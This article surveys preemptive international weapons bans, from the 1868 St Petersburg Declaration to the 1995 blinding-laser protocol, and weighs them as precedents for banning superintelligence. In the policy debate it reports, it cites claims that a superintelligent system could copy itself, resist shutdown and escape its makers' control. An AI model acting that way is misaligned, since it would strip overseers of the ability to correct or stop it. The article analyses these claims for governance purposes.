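# Preemptive international bans on technologies as precedent for prohibiting superintelligence

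## What a preemptive ban is and why it is cited in the superintelligence debate

A preemptive ban is a prohibition that countries agree on before a technology exists or before anyone has used it widely. Most of these agreements concern weapons. In 1868 a group of mostly European governments renounced small exploding bullets that their armies had barely begun to issue. In 1995 a diplomatic conference outlawed lasers designed to blind soldiers, just after two models had come up for sale. Since 2025 a campaign backed by AI researchers and public figures has asked governments for a similar ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Some of the campaigners cite past agreements as evidence that governments can agree to one.

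### When a ban can come

Governments can act against a technology while it is still an idea. In 2005, the UN General Assembly called on countries to prohibit human cloning, which no laboratory has verifiably achieved. Governments can also wait until a working device exists and ban it before anyone uses it, as they did with blinding lasers. Or they can act soon after first use. In 1976, the General Assembly approved a convention against altering the environment as a method of war, after the United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the monsoon.

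Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict at the University of Hamburg, used slightly different categories in a seminar at the University of Oxford. He calls regulation "ex ante" if it comes before a weapon's first use in battle, whether or not the weapon exists yet. He distinguishes this from rules made while a weapon is new and still rare, and from rules made after years of wide use.

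Timing matters because a technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort. Once the harms are plain, control has become slow and expensive. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, takes this dilemma from the writer David Collingridge and argues that the best time to act is when a usable weapon is imminent. By then officials have stopped dismissing it as science fiction, but no army depends on it yet. The post's only historical evidence for this is the blinding-laser ban, so its argument is plausible but rests on one success.

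Superintelligence does not fit neatly into this scheme. No company has announced a superintelligent system, but companies already sell the systems from which one might grow. Those who fear superintelligence most also doubt that there would be any safe interval between the first working system and the harm. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares continued development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog. If that comparison is right, waiting until superintelligence is imminent is risky, because nobody can tell how near it is.

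### How a treaty comes to bind, and what it can forbid

The first step is adoption, which the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* describes as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a proposed text. The treaty then opens for signature, but signing usually doesn't bind a country. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature that still needs ratification expresses a willingness to continue the process. It also obliges the signatory, in good faith, not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A country consents to be bound and becomes a state party when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines entry into force as the moment when the treaty becomes legally binding. Many treaties require a set number of ratifications before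 they enter into force.

The General Assembly adopted the environmental modification convention in December 1976, countries began signing it in May 1977, and it entered into force in October 1978 after the twentieth ratification. The United States did not ratify it until 1980. The ban on blinding lasers took a shorter route because negotiators added it as a protocol to an existing treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* counts 110 ratifications of that protocol by July 2024. A treaty does not directly bind countries that have not joined it, although a ban can still make a weapon disreputable for them.

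A treaty can restrict the research, development, production, possession, transfer or use of a technology. The environmental convention prohibits only military or other hostile use. The blinding-laser protocol prohibits using or transferring the weapons, but not making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. According to a Hoover Institution essay, it bans production, possession and transfer, and gives an international organization intrusive powers to verify compliance.

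Drafters of preemptive bans most often leave research unrestricted. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum to delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, proposed a ban on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action). It would have restricted research and development only if the technology could be used only for such weapons, or if the developer explicitly intended it for them. Self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones would have stayed legal.

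A ban on superintelligence has to apply at an earlier stage than most of these bans. Its advocates expect that a finished system would escape human control, and a ban on using it would then come too late. They therefore want to prohibit development, and Scher would restrict AI research as well.

### The agreements

The agreements that bear most on the question differ a good deal in how early they came and in who accepted them.

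| Agreement | State of the technology then | What it forbids | Did the leading powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1868, St Petersburg Declaration | Exploding bullets existed; armies had hardly used them | Use of small exploding projectiles in wars between the parties | Yes, the main European powers |
| 1899, Hague declaration on balloons | Balloons existed; airplanes did not | Dropping explosives from balloons or similar new craft, for five years | Most did; Britain did not |
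| 1967, Outer Space Treaty | Rockets and warheads existed; no country had put a nuclear weapon in orbit | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Yes |
| 1972, Biological Weapons Convention | Several states had produced the weapons; few had used them | Development, production, possession, transfer | Yes, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| 1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | First interceptor sites built or under construction | Nationwide missile defense; sea-, air-, space-based and mobile systems | A treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union only; the United States left in 2002 |
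| 1976, environmental modification convention | Cloud seeding tried in war; larger effects hypothetical | Hostile use with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects | United States and Soviet Union yes; China in 2005; France stayed out |
| 1995, protocol on blinding lasers | Prototypes; two models on offer | Use and transfer | Yes; the United States in 2009 |
| 1997, Mine Ban Treaty | Decades of wide use | Use, development, production, possession, transfer | No: the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
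| 2005, UN Declaration on Human Cloning | Cloned mammals; no confirmed human clone | Non-binding call to prohibit human cloning | Split: the United States voted for, China and Britain against |
| 2008, Convention on Cluster Munitions | Decades of wide use | Use, development, production, possession, transfer | No: the United States, Russia and China stayed out |
| 2017, Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Used in 1945; nine states armed | Use, threat of use, development, possession, transfer | No nuclear-armed state joined |
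| No agreement yet: autonomous weapons | Precursors in service | Nothing specific; CCW members took up the issue in 2013 | Not applicable |

The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are not preemptive, but they are included because they show whether a ban achieves anything when the strongest military powers reject it. The nonbinding declaration on cloning is the only entry aimed at a civilian technology.

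### The Statement on Superintelligence and the position in December 2026

The best-known form of this demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. It was published on October 22, 2025, and covered that day in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In a single sentence, the signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". The accompanying text defines the target as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks"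 instead, a lower bar that would apply to a system sooner.

More than 71,000 people have signed. Among the first were the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They ask for a conditional prohibition, which is unusual. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, by contrast, was set to expire after five years regardless of what had been learned by then. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

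The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64 percent said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent did not want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to count everyone who did not endorse today's unregulated development, which is not the same as opposing a race.

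As of December 2026, no treaty on superintelligence exists, and the leading companies are openly trying to build it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, cites the AI company Anthropic's Mythos model as one sign of their progress. In April, Anthropic held Mythos back from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later offered the public a scaled-back version. Miotti also reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat and asked for binding limits.

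Legislators in the United States and Britain have begun drafting bills on superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and allies proposed the American bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill has not become law, and *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits it would outlaw. In September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the AI race. The Future of Life Institute's response, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

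### The argument from precedent

Written out, the reasoning that connects the old treaties to the new demand goes like this:

1. States have renounced promising technologies in advance.
2. Historians and diplomats can identify what made those renunciations possible.
3. Superintelligence shares enough of those features, or governments and campaigners can bring them about.

Therefore an international prohibition on superintelligence is achievable.

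The second half of premise 3 matters because some conditions that helped earlier bans, such as a weapon's limited usefulness, were there from the start, while campaigners can work to create others, such as public revulsion.

Before the superintelligence campaign, Human Rights Watch made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Its 2015 memorandum cited the blinding-laser protocol as a model for banning them. It listed five similarities between the two technologies, including the threat to civilians and the risk that the weapons would spread to repressive governments and armed groups. Human Rights Watch acknowledged many differences but argued that the revolutionary nature of autonomous weapons strengthened the case for a ban. As of 2026, the CCW has no protocol banning autonomous weapons.

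Advocates of a superintelligence ban mostly cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Miotti compares advanced AI to the bomb because both need a large industrial process that outsiders can trace, and he proposes a "trust but verify" regime. Some think rivalry with China rules out agreement. Miotti replies that people said the same about nuclear nonproliferation, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima and left five countries with their arsenals. It is evidence that states can limit the spread of a technology some of them already hold, whereas a superintelligence ban would need every state to forgo the technology.

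Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws on the same history in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. He is less reassured by it, and credits the avoidance of nuclear disaster to statecraft, luck and some very narrow margins. He bases his case on states' self-interest instead. He argues that someone commands a nuclear weapon, whereas a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. No state would gain from a technology that stripped every state of its sovereignty, so in principle all governments should be able to agree to a ban. He wants Britain to prohibit development at home first and then gather a coalition.

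That reasoning works only on governments that believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They see the public's failure to understand the threat as the main obstacle. They think the record clearly shows that humanity can hold a technology back. They point out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be, and that American states even license hairdressers. They think society regulates far too much, but that it would be absurd to restrain medicine and housing while exempting the one technology that could kill everyone. Their examples show that governments can slow an industry, but most are domestic rules, which give little evidence about whether rival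 countries would accept the same restraint together.

Scher uses precedent the most cautiously. The sixteen-article MIRI draft would ban AI training above a certain scale, monitor medium-sized training, place AI chips in supervised facilities and create an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA. Scher compares it with the American-Soviet arms agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs). He cites these precedents to answer people who call the idea crazy, and claims that the things in the draft "have been done before to some extent". But he explicitly does not want listeners to conclude that the whole is "a super normal thing".

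He then lists the differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. More powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous, and people do not yet fear it as they do germs and nerve gas. AI also involves far more money. He puts the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, and the shares of the chip designer Nvidia at $4 trillion in August 2025. Those figures measure different things, but he roughly estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was. One difference favors a ban, which is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too, whereas a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage.

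Opponents of the argument consider such differences decisive. They say no earlier ban resembles this one, so premise 3 can fail even if premise 1 is true. In their view, the states that gave up blinding lasers or nuclear weapons in orbit lost nothing that their armed forces needed or that an economy depended on. The Hoover Institution essay names four obstacles to regulating AI by treaty: unclear definitions, the mixture of permitted and prohibited uses, strategic rivalry, and the difficulty of verification. A similar dispute has taken place over autonomous weapons. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the blinding-laser protocol by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, but rejected it as a model because autonomous weapons share few traits with those lasers or with anything else that states have successfully banned.

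## Military usefulness: why states give up some weapons and keep others

The suspicion that states give up only the weapons they can do without dates back at least to 1928, when the legal scholar Morton Royse wrote in a book on aerial bombardment that rules of war restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". If Royse was right, generals' opinion of a weapon matters more than the humanitarian language of the treaty banning it, and superintelligence would be about the hardest technology anyone has proposed banning.

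The rule needs adjusting for a weapon that nobody has used yet. Its military utility (the advantage armed forces expect from it) is a forecast, and such forecasts are often too high or too low. Utility also differs between states, because each buys weapons to suit the way it expects to fight. A state that expects a new weapon to help its rivals more than itself may support a ban because the weapon looks useful.

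A fair test of the rule needs evidence of what officials thought of a weapon before they decided whether to give it up. If historians instead infer from a ban that the weapon was useless, no case could disprove the rule. The evidence is patchy for the nineteenth century but very good for biological weapons, because the once-secret papers are now public.

### Exploding bullets, 1868

Exploding bullets were first made to blow up ammunition wagons and went off only against a hard surface. By 1867 a newer type also exploded on contact with soft targets such as the human body, causing terrible wounds. The Russian government offered to give up the bullets if other states did the same, and called a conference in St Petersburg. Nineteen states, nearly all of them European, became parties to the resulting declaration, which covers explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams.

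Detlev Vagts, a historian of the laws of war, later described the exploding bullets as "certainly not devoid of all military utility". Russia may have sought the ban because of its 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, or simply to stop the bullets before other armies adopted them widely. Britain had a small army and relied on technology to make up for its size, both in Europe and in its empire. It obtained a clause that limited the declaration to wars between the parties. The peoples Britain fought in its colonies were not parties, so the British army could still use exploding bullets against them.

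That clause fits Royse's rule closely. Both sides in a European war would have had the bullets, so neither would have lost an advantage if they gave them up together. Britain refused to give them up for colonial wars, where only one side would have had them.

The later ban on expanding bullets fits this pattern less well, because a leading power gave up a weapon it considered useful, though a fairly minor one. In the late 1890s a British factory at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded in the body, because the army's new rifle left small wounds that rarely killed at once. British ministers argued that the dum-dum was legal because it did not explode. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended it on the ground that a "savage" would keep advancing after two or three hits. Other delegations backed a ban, partly because it would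 mostly hurt Britain. Some British officers still wanted the bullet, but by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban because the damage to its reputation had become too great.

### Bombs from balloons, 1899 to 1945

The 1899 conference also prohibited dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates disliked the balloon's inaccuracy but expected a more accurate steerable airship before long, so they limited the ban to five years. Arthur Kuhn, writing on the law of the air in 1910, thought a key reason they accepted the ban was that nobody had made much progress in using aircraft for attack. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Austria-Hungary ratified the declaration, but Britain refused. In 1899 Lord Wolseley had urged the British forces to look into bombing from balloons, arguing that better weapons could compensate for smaller numbers.

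By 1907 the two sides had switched positions. France, Germany and Italy had advanced in aeronautics and opposed extending the ban. Britain, now worried that aircraft would threaten its supremacy at sea, supported an extension. The second Hague conference produced a new declaration, but too few major powers ratified it for it to have much effect. Delegates also extended the rules of land warfare to forbid bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which restricted targets without banning the aircraft themselves.

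An Italian pilot carried out the first bombing from an airplane in November 1911, during Italy's war against the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had raided enemy cities. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians, but the governments never adopted them. At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers. Some delegations doubted that this would achieve much while countries kept civil aircraft they could put to military use, and the plan failed. During the Second World War, the major powers bombed cities on a massive scale.

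These efforts had some effect. When French aircraft made their first large raid on German factories in 1915, France felt obliged to explain that the factories made poison gas. The League cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and governments pledged early in the Second World War to avoid civilian targets. Diplomats could build on these efforts when they later wrote better rules, but they did not reach a formal agreement on attacking ground targets from the air until 1977.

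The 1899 ban is the clearest case of states changing their forecast for a technology after agreeing to ban it. They agreed while the technology looked poor, and the leading states abandoned the ban as soon as the technology looked promising. Britain's later support shows that fear of falling behind can win a ban new supporters, though in 1907 it did not persuade the countries that were ahead.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

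In 1969 the United States had stocks of lethal germs, incapacitating germs and crop diseases, and international law did not forbid it to own them. The New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* notes that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons but not their possession. The United States had not ratified the protocol.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, traces the review that ended the program to a memorandum of April 30, 1969. In it, Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked the National Security Council (NSC) to study chemical and biological programs because he expected public criticism of them to grow. The Vietnam War had already turned many people against those programs. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed to the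 studies, which formally began on May 28. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger's, sent him papers arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use.

By October the NSC staff had condensed the agencies' findings into ten pages, now public as the U.S. State Department's *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*. It describes biological agents as highly toxic, cheap, "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could be confident of confining the effects or predicting them. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", and gave these reasons:

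- Commanders could not rely on the weapons or control them.
- In an all-out nuclear war they would probably be redundant.
- Detecting an attack, delivering a counterattack and infecting the target population would all take time, so retaliation in kind would come too late.

The staff considered incapacitating germs hardly more useful. It saw an advantage only in using them first, against an unprepared and unsophisticated enemy who could not escalate.

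The paper set out four options: keep a full capability, keep only incapacitating agents, keep research for both offense and defense, or keep research for defense alone. For each of the first three, the staff judged the political damage serious or unacceptable and the military gain doubtful. According to the typed text, every agency supported the last option, but someone added "except JCS" by hand, meaning the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

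Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, was pressing for the same result. On October 22 he reminded Kissinger that a scientific panel had recommended renouncing offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. Agency officials met on October 30 and sent the underlying report back for revision, according to minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019). They asked for a clearer line between offensive and defensive research and separate treatment of a British draft treaty. The NSC took up the revised report on November 18.

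In 1969 Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare. The order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), limited the U.S. biological program to defensive research such as immunization, though it allowed research into offensive uses where that was necessary to develop a defense. It also required the defense secretary to recommend how to dispose of the existing weapons.

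The same review also dealt with chemical weapons and tear gas, which makes it an unusually good test of Royse's rule.

| Weapon | The staff's view of its usefulness | Nixon's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal biological weapons | No clearly defined military utility | Renounce entirely |
| Incapacitating biological weapons | No significant advantage, except in first use against a weak enemy | Renounce entirely |
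| Lethal chemical weapons | Could answer a chemical attack in kind and force the attacker into protective clothing too; doubtful value once a war turned nuclear | Renounce first use; keep a capability to deter and retaliate |
| Tear gas | Made it easier to kill the enemy in Vietnam with fewer American casualties | No renunciation |

One president made all these decisions at once, under the same public criticism, and he gave up the least where his staff saw the most military use. This is stronger evidence for the rule than either Hague case, because the staff wrote down its assessments before he decided.

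Low military usefulness was probably not the only reason Nixon renounced biological weapons. The staff weighed political as well as military drawbacks in every option. America's ambassador to the UN also warned that an unsettled policy would leave the delegation in considerable difficulty, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the records. Nixon saw a political gain too. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such a thing, as Wampler recounts. Not every soldier thought the weapons were useless, either. In 1964 a retired head of the American program had claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Most likely, the weapons' low usefulness made them easy to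 give up, and political pressure gave Nixon a reason to do so.

### From the renunciation to the convention

According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Britain had already suggested in a working paper separating biological from chemical weapons and dealing with the biological ones first. Britain then presented a draft convention in the summer of 1969. The NSC staff saw that the United States could support the draft only if it limited itself to defensive research, and Nixon's order endorsed the draft's principles and objectives.

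The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, and many non-aligned countries tended to agree. Talks in 1970 produced no agreement. On March 30, 1971, the Soviet side introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins, which an American memorandum published by the U.S. State Department called "a substantial shift toward our position". On August 5 the two superpowers submitted separate but identical texts, and the Geneva committee finished its work in September.

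The General Assembly approved the Biological Weapons Convention on December 16, 1971, by 110 votes to none with one abstention, according to Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law. It opened for signature on April 10, 1972. Negotiators had reached agreement by leaving out chemical weapons, which armies still wanted. A separate convention on chemical weapons followed in 1993.

Low usefulness also made the text easier to agree on, because a state that expects little from a weapon has less to fear if another state cheats. Trager (2022) makes this point about both conventions in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that monitoring was less essential because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons. The later chemical convention includes monitoring and the biological one does not, which Trager attributes to the greater battlefield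 value of chemical weapons. The Soviet Union, which secretly kept its biological program, evidently valued biological weapons more than the United States did.

### Do states ever give up weapons they value?

Heather Williams, who directs the nuclear program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has developed this pattern into a general theory. In *Disarmament by Replacement*, Williams (2026) writes that states have often disarmed weapons they no longer needed but "have almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Typically, a new capability does the old weapon's job better, and governments can then give up the obsolescent weapon. Her examples include crossbows, cavalry, zeppelins, dreadnoughts and biological weapons. An earlier version, summarized in the Belfer Center's *Disarmament by Replacement*, presented the argument as an alternative to theories that credit moral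 pressure or easing tensions between states.

The American renunciation of biological weapons best fits the idea that states give up weapons they can replace, because nuclear weapons could already destroy a population faster and more predictably. But redundancy was only one of the staff's objections. Biological weapons would have been slow and hard to control even without the atomic bomb. Replacement also does little to explain why many governments without nuclear weapons voted for the convention.

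Aerial bombing is a harder case for the idea that replacing a weapon helps a ban. Armies eventually gave up the bombing balloon, but only because airplanes and airships did the job better. The 1899 declaration had tried to cover future aircraft too, and it failed because of them. Replacement can eliminate a particular device while making the practice behind it far more destructive. Williams similarly worries that in a world without nuclear weapons, something worse might have taken their place.

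The bullet bans come closest to being a counterexample. European states gave up exploding bullets that had some military value, and Britain later gave up the dum-dum while parts of its army still wanted it. But the first sacrifice was mutual, the second was small, and neither decided who would win a major war. These cases show that states can give up militarily useful weapons, but they are consistent with the claim that states almost never do.

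The theory is also limited as a guide to preemptive bans because it concerns disarmament, which Williams defines as reducing stocks of a weapon and reliance on it. A preemptive ban comes before any army relies on the weapon. That should make a ban easier, but the events of 1907 suggest that the advantage is small once a government believes the weapon could be decisive.

### How useful superintelligence looks

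In military usefulness, superintelligence resembles the airplane of 1907 much more than the germ weapons of 1969. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to bring "a profound reordering of the determinants of global military power". Williams lists a capability invented by an AI agent among the things that might one day replace nuclear weapons. The companies trying to build superintelligence also expect enormous profits, an incentive that was absent for germ weapons such as anthrax. Trager writes that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

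Governments do regulate very useful technologies. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, mentions aviation, spaceflight and nuclear fission as examples. Those rules mostly separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones and leave the technology in place, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence would prohibit the technology itself.

Advocates such as Des Browne answer that the forecast is wrong because no state could control such a system. They accept Royse's rule and dispute only the estimate of effectiveness. The 1969 review offers some support for their argument, since American officials counted it against germ weapons that they were hard to control, and Nixon gave them up.

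The comparison has weak points. The United States had been running an offensive biological program since the 1940s, so its officials were judging a weapon they knew. They also had nuclear weapons to fall back on. A half-developed germ weapon gave its owner very little, whereas each step toward superintelligence has so far produced a system that people will pay for, so a government could accept that the last step would be disastrous and still want to get as close to it as possible.

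Advocates therefore have to show that superintelligence is dangerous and also that its makers would probably lose control of it before anyone could use it to win a lasting advantage. It would also help to show that weaker, controllable AI can deliver most of the benefits. Williams's replacement mechanism would then favor a ban, because the safer technology would make the more dangerous one unnecessary.

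Opponents of the ban who appeal to usefulness also need grounds for thinking that whoever builds superintelligence could keep control of it, or that the chance of doing so is high enough to justify the risk. The value of today's AI is not sufficient grounds, because the ban targets a system whose defining danger is that it may not obey.

Suppose a leader thinks that a superintelligent system would stay under control with probability *p*, bringing a gain *G*, and would otherwise cause a loss *L*. Building it looks worthwhile if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *L* is the death of everyone in the country, even a 90 percent chance of control may be far too low. But this assumes that holding back avoids the loss. If a rival will build the system anyway and is just as likely to lose control of it, the leader faces much the same danger either way, and holding back gives up only the chance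 of *G*. The advocates' reply therefore has to convince the leaders of every country capable of building superintelligence, and each of them must also believe that the others are convinced.

Leaders would have to accept a contested technical claim. Trager wrote in 2022 that AI researchers agree that systems with the wrong goals are dangerous, but disagree about how dangerous. They still disagree about this, and so about the value of *p*. Nixon's advisers could draw on decades of work with actual germs, but nobody can test whether a superintelligent system stays under control until somebody has built one. Leaders would therefore have to judge its usefulness from theory and from the behavior of weaker systems.

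## Building alarm before anyone is harmed: the ban on blinding lasers

Before a technology exists, neither its opponents nor its developers have much evidence about its effects. Campaigners against landmines in the 1990s could point to thousands of amputees, but an unused weapon has no victims, and officials can dismiss it as science fiction. The campaigners who won the 1995 ban on blinding lasers got around this by pointing to the victims of an older weapon. They were also lucky that two arms makers brought blinding lasers to market just before the decisive conference.

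### The campaign, 1986 to 1994

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. Even a low-energy beam can destroy part of the retina, because the eye focuses it to a point. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people, arguing that it would cause unnecessary suffering. Doswald-Beck (1996), a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. A few states that wanted such weapons objected, and most of the others knew about plans for lasers in space but had never heard of lasers for infantry. The conference merely asked governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden tried again at the UN that year and the next, and met the same indifference.

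The ICRC then set out to establish whether the threat was real. Its staff found several articles on such weapons in military journals, and it held four meetings of experts:

- In June 1989, specialists in lasers, eye medicine, psychology and law discussed whether armies were likely to get the weapons and whether the weapons would usually blind.
- In mid-1990, a smaller group studied the technology and the injuries in detail.
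- In November 1990, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds.
- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, discussed what the law should be.

The ICRC called the third meeting because opponents of a ban argued that it is better to be blinded than killed. But most people hit by ordinary weapons survive. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, says that about a quarter of casualties from conventional weapons such as rifles die, and that half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Blinded soldiers never return to duty. Surgeons can seldom save an eye injured by a laser, and no prosthesis can replace it. The experts had no victim of a laser weapon to show, but they could show what the injury would be and how it compared with others. They disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding weapons, but most wanted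 a new protocol to the CCW.

Many officials still could not see why the law should limit what happens to soldiers in combat. The lasers would be accurate and would not kill, so the usual objections to cruel weapons did not quite apply.

In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly so that governments could tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the request left room for other protocols too, which created an opening for a ban on blinding lasers. Because the conference was likely to require consensus, a few hostile states could have blocked the ban, so the ICRC set out to persuade governments to support it.

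The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already published the experts' reports as a book, but it needed something more people would read. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Political scientists call this grafting, which means extending an existing taboo to a new weapon. The comparison worked because the injury was the same and governments had already outlawed gas. In a companion paper, the ICRC answered skeptics' questions, including whether a ban would interfere with other military lasers.

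The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups joined the call for a ban. Lasers never became a cause for the wider public as landmines had. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity endorsed a laser ban in resolutions that also covered mines. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favor of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

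### Two weapons for sale and a reversal in Washington

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco showed a portable laser at an arms fair in Southeast Asia, with a sales leaflet saying it could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device for finding and jamming enemy optical sights. It could also permanently blind a person up to a kilometer away. Doswald-Beck writes that the news looked discouraging but helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed that such weapons were far off. It also showed that the weapons would spread beyond a few armies.

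By then the Pentagon had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, according to some estimates Peters cites. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) traces how American policy changed. In January an American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers would outweigh any humanitarian benefit. In February President Clinton argued that talks on lasers would distract from landmines. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programs, many of them previously unknown, and drew on an Army legal review obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. On July 31, fifty-one members of Congress asked the defense secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

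Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. On August 31 the Army awarded a production contract for the LCMS. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and support negotiations on a ban. On October 5 the deputy defense secretary canceled the LCMS, a $275 million program that was to supply about 2,500 devices. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

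The comparison with gas therefore only partly explains the ban. Together with the medical evidence, it helped persuade countries, most of which had no such weapon to give up. The United States, which had the most publicized program, changed its mind after its once-secret work became a public embarrassment, Congress intervened and a foreign competitor, Norinco's laser, appeared. The Norinco laser also meant that American soldiers might be among the victims. A Marine Corps paper had already warned that marines who looked at the enemy through binoculars risked permanent blindness.

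### What the protocol forbids

The conference opened in Vienna on September 25, 1995, and adopted the laser ban on October 13 as the CCW's fourth protocol. Its main negotiations, on landmines, broke down.

Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It also prohibits transferring them to anyone, including armed groups. It protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The clause about combat functions settled an argument over the American phrase "specifically designed". The French delegation took this to mean "exclusively", which would have allowed any blinding weapon that could also jam a gunsight. The ICRC persuaded delegates to spell out the broader American reading.

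Article 2 requires armies to take all feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with their other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment.

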